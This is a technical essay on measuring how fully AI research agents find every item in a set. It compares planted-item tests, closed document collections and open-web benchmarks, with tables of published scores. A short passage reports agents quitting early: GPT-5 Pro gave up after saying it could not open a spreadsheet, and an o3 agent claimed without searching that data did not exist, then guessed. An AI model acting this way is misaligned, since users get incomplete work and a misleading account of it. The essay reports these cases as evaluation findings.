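Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The officers considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lie at an odd angle. In others, it lay in plain view, where no attacker would put it. The officers considered 65% of the images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. The researchers conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how many real threats officers would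 catch.

The flaws that officers can see may not matter very much. The average detection rate at the airport was 88%. Even if officers had caught all of the unrealistic images, which made up 34% of the total, they would still have caught about 82% of the others, since (88 − 34)/66 is 0.82. The larger unknown is whether the realistic-looking images resemble a weapon that someone has carefully hidden. Real threats are too rare for anyone to measure their detection rate for comparison.

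Planting items also changes how people search, because they miss more targets when targets are rare. Airports project images of weapons onto X-ray scans partly to keep officers alert. An estimate from planted items may therefore apply only to searches with planted items. By varying the number of planted contracts, a benchmark could test whether language models also become less thorough when matches are rare.

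The detection rates are still useful for comparing officers. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite a finding that officers who detect more projected weapons also do better on a certification test. Such comparisons require only that better searchers do better on both kinds of item, even if one kind is harder to find.

### When failure on a constructed test is a lower bound

Hong and colleagues defend simple tests by arguing that real work is more complex, so they expect models to degrade even more in practice. By this reasoning, an agent that misses a quarter of the easy contracts written for the test will miss at least a quarter of the real ones, so the estimate of 15 missing contracts is a minimum.

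The argument holds if the planted items are, on average, at least as easy to find as the natural ones. This is probably true of a plainly worded contract that repeats the question and stands out from its surroundings. But constructed items aren't always easier to find. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 99% of the time with near misses scattered among random strings, and 51% of the time in the lists of real words. Natural facts may also appear more than once, giving an agent several chances to notice them. Its failure rate on dates planted once may therefore overstate how often it would miss natural ones.

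The conditions of the search also have to match. GPT-5.4 found the alphabetical run 62% of the time with an output limit of 16,000 tokens and 92% of the time with a limit of 128,000, so failures under the tighter limit don't establish how an agent with a higher limit would do. Because of chance, an agent that misses five of 20 written contracts might have a true miss rate as low as 9%, so a test of that size is too small to support the claim that it misses "at least a quarter".

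Success on easier items doesn't support such an inference. Even if the agent had found all 20 contracts written for the test, the manager couldn't tell how many of the real ones it would miss.

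## Whether results carry over to gathering from the open web

The purchasing manager's contracts are all in one archive, but many exhaustive tasks have no such archive. An agent asked for every known incident in which a pathogen escaped from a laboratory, for example, has to search the open web, and nobody has a full list to check its answers against. People would therefore like to infer an agent's recall on the web from its recall on a constructed test.

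Whether results carry over to the open web depends on whether they are scores, rankings or training gains. Suppose agent A finds 80% of the items in a constructed test and agent B finds 60%. The scores carry over if A also finds 80% of the items on the web and B finds 60%. The ranking carries over if A still finds more than B, even if the figures drop to 50% and 30%. Training gains carry over if practice on constructed tasks increases the share of items B finds on the web, even if that share differs from its score on the constructed test.

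Which results need to carry over to the open web depends on who is using them. A health official who wants to know how many laboratory leaks are missing from a list needs the scores to carry over. A company choosing between the two agents needs only the ranking, and a developer may be satisfied if training on the benchmark improves an agent's performance on the open web. If the scores carry over, the ranking does too, but the ranking can stay the same even when every score falls by half.

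### What the open web adds

An agent with a closed collection could in principle read every document, but on the web it sees only what a search engine returns. The engine cuts off its results at some point. Its owner doesn't disclose how it ranks pages and can change the method at any time.

The size of the answer is often unknown too. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) wrote the 89 web-research tasks in *Deep Research Bench* at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-assisted research. Ten of the tasks ask for a list of things that fit a description. For some of these, an agent can start from an existing list. To find the US government departments that have had a cybersecurity breach, for example, it can check each department. The task of finding laboratory leaks has no such starting list and no known total, so an agent cannot tell whether it has found them all. Bosse and colleagues note that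 such tasks take people hours or days and often leave them unsure whether they have overlooked something.

Some pages also can't be retrieved. Most news sites block the crawler that feeds Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Bosse and colleagues' agents try to read live web pages with a browser first, then a direct request, and then a commercial service for hard-to-download pages.

Pages that do load may change from one month to the next. A task can become harder if a site removes the only page about a leak, or much easier if somebody publishes a review of all the known leaks. Such a review would raise every agent's recall without any agent having improved.

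### How sure the open-web gold sets are

Benchmark makers can't control the web, but they can choose questions whose answers are easy to determine. Gupta and colleagues tied each of DeepSearchQA's 900 prompts to a date or to a source that shouldn't change. The question about countries with one to two million people specifies World Bank data from 2023 and excludes any country without immunisation data for that year. Anyone can download the table and filter it, so the gold set can include every correct answer in that table. The web task then resembles searching a closed collection that holds a single document, whose source is named in the question.

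Other prompts are less clearly bounded. One asks which of eight games consoles sold more than 100 million units, counting all the variations in each family, according to company websites and press releases. No single table gives the answer, so the gold set depends on the benchmark's three reviewers, who can all overlook the same press release.

*WideSearch*, which Wong and colleagues built by hand in 2025, has 200 tasks that each require a complete table of a set's members and several facts about each. *Ko-WideSearch*, which borrows this format, reports that *WideSearch*'s human annotators agreed closely on the gold tables. Their agreement is good evidence that the membership rules were clear, but weaker evidence that the tables are complete, because two people who use the same search engine are likely to miss the same obscure members.

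The Korean version has 228 tables with 4,262 rows in all. Each question has to name a closed, finite set. One asks for the low-cost airlines flying in Korea as of June 2026, and the answer has nine. Another asks for the elected head of every metropolitan province in two successive local elections. Korea has 17 of these provinces, so the table must have 34 rows, and a missing row would be obvious. There is no such outside count for the airlines, so an airline that both the building agent and the checking agent missed would go unnoticed.

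Open-web gold sets are therefore most reliable when an election, a league or a statistics office has already determined their members. Benchmark makers have good reason to prefer such questions, but they leave out much of what makes the open web difficult. A benchmark of official lists can't show how well an agent would do on the laboratory leaks.

### Stopping early, padding the list and filling in the facts

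DeepSearchQA sorts answers into four groups: those that match the gold set exactly, those that contain only some of the correct items, those that contain all of them plus wrong ones, and those that contain none of them. The table gives the results Gupta and colleagues published with the benchmark. The "some missing" column is 100% minus the other three groups, and the answers it counts may also include wrong items.

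| Agent | Exactly right | Some missing | All found, with extras | None found | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 66.1% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro, high reasoning | 65.2% | 12.6% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 79.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.4% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 20.8% | 9.9% | 12.8% | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 23.9% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 66.5 |

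All five agents left items out more often than they returned a complete list with wrong items added. GPT-5 gave more exactly correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro Preview but had a lower F1, because it more often found nothing. GPT-5 would therefore suit someone who needs a complete list, and Gemini someone who can use a partial one.

Some agents stopped when they hit an obstacle. For a question about airport punctuality, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the data, reported that it couldn't open Excel files, and gave up. Gemini's agent found the same data, kept looking elsewhere and got part of the answer. On another question, GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists in a library's manuscript collection but left in those who had held a certain professorship, whom the question excluded.

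Bosse and colleagues saw early stopping too. When asked for a list of facilities that met certain criteria, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 ran a general search and then checked each candidate it found. A more thorough researcher would have listed the companies that might own such a facility and searched for each one. On a different task, o3 ran no searches before answering that the data didn't exist and giving a guess. The instructions were deliberately brief, so firmer ones might have led to more thorough searching.

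Scores have risen a lot since then. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi reports a DeepSearchQA score of 94.2% for Anthropic's 2026 release of these models, close to the 94.4% of an earlier preview model. If this is an F1 score, the benchmark's main measure, many of the lists could still be incomplete.

On *Ko-WideSearch*, most of the errors are in the facts about set members rather than in finding the members. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 92.8 for set members but only 53.7 for rows, where a row counts only if every fact in it is correct. It got 19.3% of the tables entirely right. More searching didn't help. The two agents that searched most, averaging 66 and 57 tool calls per table, were among the weakest on rows, while GPT-5.5 averaged 33.

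The paper also compares tables whose contents are all on one page with tables that an agent has to assemble from several sources. GPT-5.5's row score was 75.1 on the 27 single-page tables and 50.8 on the other 201, a gap of 24 points. The paper notes that the gap partly reflects difficulty, because all 27 are in the easiest of three difficulty tiers. Its averages suggest that difficulty accounts for little of the gap. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.9 on the 116 tables in the easiest tier, and about 54 on the 89 of those that were not single-page, so the gap within that tier is still 21 points.

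However, this gap concerns the facts about each member, not the members themselves. The benchmark counts a table as multi-source if at least one fact is missing from the page that lists the members, so single-source and multi-source tables both have such a page. That probably explains much of the high score for set members. For the laboratory leaks, the members would be scattered over many pages.

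### The same systems on fixed and live search

GPT-5 scored 59.9% with live Google search. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 55.9% with keyword matching and 70.1% with matching by meaning. Chen, Ma and colleagues give the Google figure for reference, and the comparison is fair only if that figure covers the same 830 questions. If it does, using the closed test to predict the web score would have given a result four points too low with keyword matching and ten points too high with matching by meaning.

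These questions have one answer each, so even a perfect match would not test recall on lists. In the closed test, GPT-5 retrieved 61.7% of the labelled evidence with the weaker search tool and 79.0% with the stronger one. The Google run has no equivalent figures, because nobody has labelled all the evidence on the web.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called OpenResearcher. Their paper, *OpenResearcher*, lists scores for four systems on both BrowseComp-Plus and the original BrowseComp, which uses the live web.

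| System | BrowseComp-Plus (closed) | BrowseComp (live web) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenResearcher | 54.8% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 35.4% | 14.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.4% | 8.9% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the live scores are only about 40 to 54% of the closed ones. Part of the drop may come from the questions, because BrowseComp-Plus kept only those for which annotators could collect full evidence. This can't explain the whole drop for OpenResearcher. If it attempted all 1,266 original questions, it answered about 333 correctly on the live web. Even if all 333 were among the 830 questions that the two tests share, its live score on those would be 40%, well below its closed score of 54.8%.

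The size of the drop also differs between agents. OpenResearcher's live score was 48% of its closed score, while GPT-5's was 85% of its score with the same closed search tool. A user therefore couldn't convert closed scores into live scores with a single multiplier.

Bosse and colleagues tested 11 models on the live web and on stored copies of web pages. Their stored version, RetroSearch, still relies on Google. When an agent enters a query, the system:

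1. runs the query on Google;
2. removes any result for which it has no stored copy;
3. has a small language model write a new excerpt for each remaining page;
4. returns these results in Google's format.

This keeps the pages fixed but not the ranking, so it tests only part of the difference between a closed collection and the web. The researchers had stored about 16,000 pages for a typical list task. The table gives average scores over all 89 tasks, out of a maximum of 1.

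| Model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

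Of the 55 pairs of models, 49 kept their order, five switched and one became a tie. Most of the pairs consist of a strong model and a much weaker one, which makes the ranking look more stable. Among the five best models on the live web, only six of the ten pairs kept their order, and a buyer is most likely to be choosing between models like these. With only two runs per task, some of the changes are probably due to chance.

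The benchmark includes the list tasks that matter most here, which the researchers score by recall or F1. But they compare live and stored pages by task type only in histograms that combine all the models, so they don't show how the models rank on list tasks. Recall also has a narrower meaning in some of the tasks. An agent asked about a company's current projects might be allowed to return 15 items and get full marks if they include the three most prominent ones. This rewards judging which projects are important, but an agent could do that without finding them all.

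In *DeepResearchGym*, Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) replaced both the live web pages and the search engine that ranks them. They built their own search engine over about 87 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a collection of web pages from 2022. They then ran five research systems on 1,000 questions from Bing's search logs, once with each system's usual commercial search and once with the fixed index. A language model extracts key points from the pages that Bing users clicked on and judges what share of those points each system's report or short answer covers.

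| System | Key points covered, commercial search | Key points covered, fixed index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0% | 35.2% |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9% | 42.8% |
| Search-o1 | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Search-R1 | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The only two systems that changed places had been almost tied. Four of the five covered more key points with the fixed index, perhaps because the clicked pages come from the same collection. A system with commercial search could find equally good pages that make different points and get less credit for them.

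Scores on individual questions also changed in ways the averages don't show. For the stronger systems, key point scores on the two kinds of search correlated moderately to highly across questions. The correlation was lowest for how well the cited pages supported a report's claims. The fixed index is thus a reasonable way to rank these systems over 1,000 questions, but a poor predictor of how complete a report on a single question will be.

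### Training on a fixed collection

OpenResearcher provides the most direct evidence that training carries over to the open web. Li and colleagues took about 6,000 difficult questions with known answers and searched the web once for each, using both the question and its answer as the query. They combined the 10,000 supporting documents they found with 15 million other web pages to make an offline collection.

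A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, then tried to answer the questions without seeing the answers. It could search the collection, open a document and look for exact words in it. It produced more than 97,000 records of complete searches, some with over 100 steps. Li and colleagues kept the roughly 55,000 that ended in a correct answer and trained a smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano, to imitate them.

| Test | Search | Before training | After training |
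|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Closed collection | 20.8% | 54.8% |
| BrowseComp | Live web | 10.6% | 26.3% |
| GAIA | Live web | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | Live web | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The model improved on all three live tests without any training on live search. There is little sign that the skill was specific to the closed setting, because the model's score rose by a factor of about 2.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, the closed test, and 2.5 on BrowseComp, a live one. The gain in points was still largest on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses the same kind of search tool as the training, and this could suggest that the model had partly learned to use that tool.

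The documents mattered much more than the answer key. When Li and colleagues generated the training searches without the 10,000 supporting documents, the trained model scored only 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus. But when they trained it only on searches that had ended in a wrong answer, it scored 55.1%, about the same as with correct ones. The model apparently learned how to search even from failed attempts, as long as the collection included the supporting documents.

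These tests all measure answer accuracy. An agent that learns to stop once it has confirmed one answer could become better at BrowseComp and worse at finding every laboratory leak. Training on exhaustive tasks would avoid teaching that habit, and constructed gold sets would let trainers reward the agent for recall, but Li and colleagues didn't try this.

### Does missing items in a closed test mean missing more on the web?

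Treating an agent's score on a closed collection as an upper limit for the open web depends on several assumptions that can fail separately. The reasoning is that an agent that finds 75% of the items in a tidy closed collection would probably find at most 75% on the web, where there is more to search and more that can go wrong. Hong and colleagues made a similar argument for simple needle tests.

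**The items are no easier to find on the web.** This assumption may fail for the expense-claims example, where the agent has to find 24 claims in 300 separate emails. The web often has a complete list, as it does for the sets in *Ko-WideSearch*, where several agents scored above 90 on the F1 for set members. An agent could easily do worse on the emails than on the web task. The assumption is more plausible for the laboratory leaks, for which there is no complete list to find.

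**The web search tool may be better than the one in the test.** GPT-5 did better with Google than with keyword matching on the closed collection. The program around the model can also be better. ChatGPT with o3 outscored the o3 agent that Bosse and colleagues built, although they ran each commercial product only once per task.

**A larger collection can be harder to search.** Chen, Ma and colleagues added millions of pages to BrowseComp-Plus, enlarging it from about 100,000 pages to 9.8 million. The share of the evidence found in the top 100 results fell from 47.7% to 37.6% for the tool that matches by meaning, but rose from 4.7% to 8.0% for keyword matching, probably because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare and therefore informative.

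The agents' accuracy changed in the same directions. Qwen3-32B's fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the first tool and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with the second. Nobody had labelled the new pages, so the evidence figures may be too low, but missing labels don't affect whether an answer is correct.

Testing an agent on a saved copy of part of the web can underestimate how well it would do on the live web, because the copy may lack useful pages. Bosse and colleagues found that nine of the 11 models they tested scored higher on the live web than on stored pages, and they suggest missing pages as a possible reason. Generated records and planted items carry less of this risk because their makers can check that each fact is in the text.

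The argument is stronger for items that an agent overlooks in text it already has. Recall on the web can be split into two parts:

recall = share of items whose text the agent retrieves × share of those items that it reports

If an agent reports only 80% of the items when a test supplies all the text, and it reads web pages no better, its recall on the web can't exceed 80%, however good the search engine is. This limit holds only if each item appears once, since the agent has several chances to notice an item that appears on several retrieved pages.

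A closed test can thus give a limit for the web, but only for a particular combination of agent, search tool and type of item. Anyone using it this way should separately report what the agent missed in text it had retrieved and what it never retrieved.

### Faults in the open-web scores

When a closed score and an open-web score disagree, the open-web score may be wrong, although people tend to assume that the closed test is unrealistic.

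Chen, Ma and colleagues found several faults in BrowseComp's questions. One asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are different people with the same name. The researchers removed 13 questions because of ambiguities such as a story with three credited usernames, only one of which was in the answer key. They also removed 42 that required distances from Google Maps. Those questions had correct answers, but a fixed set of documents can't supply them, so the closed version tests a slightly different range of skills.

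Items missing from the gold sets matter more as agents improve. When the best agent on DeepSearchQA fell 18 points short of a perfect F1, a few missing items would have made little difference. A score of 94.2% is less than six points short, and errors in the gold sets could account for a substantial part of that gap. Some of the "extra" items in agents' lists may be correct items that all three reviewers missed. Scales and colleagues' revision of the QUEST answers removed almost a third of the apparent failures, which shows how large such an effect can be.

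Answers can also leak onto the web. Chen, Ma and colleagues cite a finding that the website Hugging Face alone held the answers to 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. A leak is especially damaging when the task is to find every item, because one page with the full list can raise an agent's recall from 40% to 100%.

Benchmark makers can limit this. *Ko-WideSearch* releases its questions and answers only on request. Bosse and colleagues keep most of their tasks private, and for about a quarter of all the tasks they block the web page they took the answer from. They couldn't block pages in commercial products such as ChatGPT, so they tested those products on only 66 of the 89 tasks.

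An agent's score could also fall over time even if the agent hadn't changed. *Ko-WideSearch* gives changeable facts a date, such as the size of each airline's fleet in June 2026, so the correct answer stays the same. But an agent tested two years later would have to find an old fleet figure that the airline may since have replaced. Gupta and colleagues expect to need regular manual reviews for the same reason.

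These faults don't spoil a ranking if they affect every agent equally. Leaks and holes in the answer set may affect agents unequally, because a more persistent agent is more likely to find both the leaked page, which raises its score, and correct items that the reviewers missed, which lower it.

### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies measures exhaustive recall on the same tasks with both closed and open search. Chen, Ma and colleagues measured answers to single questions, as did Li and colleagues. Ning and colleagues measured the key points in written reports, and Bosse and colleagues combined the results of their list tasks with those of their other tasks. The evidence that rankings roughly carry over therefore comes from other kinds of task, and there is no direct evidence that recall figures carry over.

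A suitable study could start with sets that an official register defines, such as the airlines licensed on a certain date. The researchers would save the relevant pages along with many others, run the same agents on the saved copy and the live web in the same week, and score both runs against the same gold set. To make the task more like the search for laboratory leaks, they could remove the register and its copies from the saved pages and block them on the web, so that agents would have to assemble the list from scattered mentions. Before running the agents, they would need to check that every airline still appeared somewhere in the saved pages and somewhere on the web that agents could reach.

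A study comparing agents' recall on closed collections and the open web would need more tasks than Bosse and colleagues had. If the difference in an agent's recall varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the average difference would be about 9.5 points with ten tasks and 3 points with 100. With only ten tasks, the study could easily miss a real gap of ten points.
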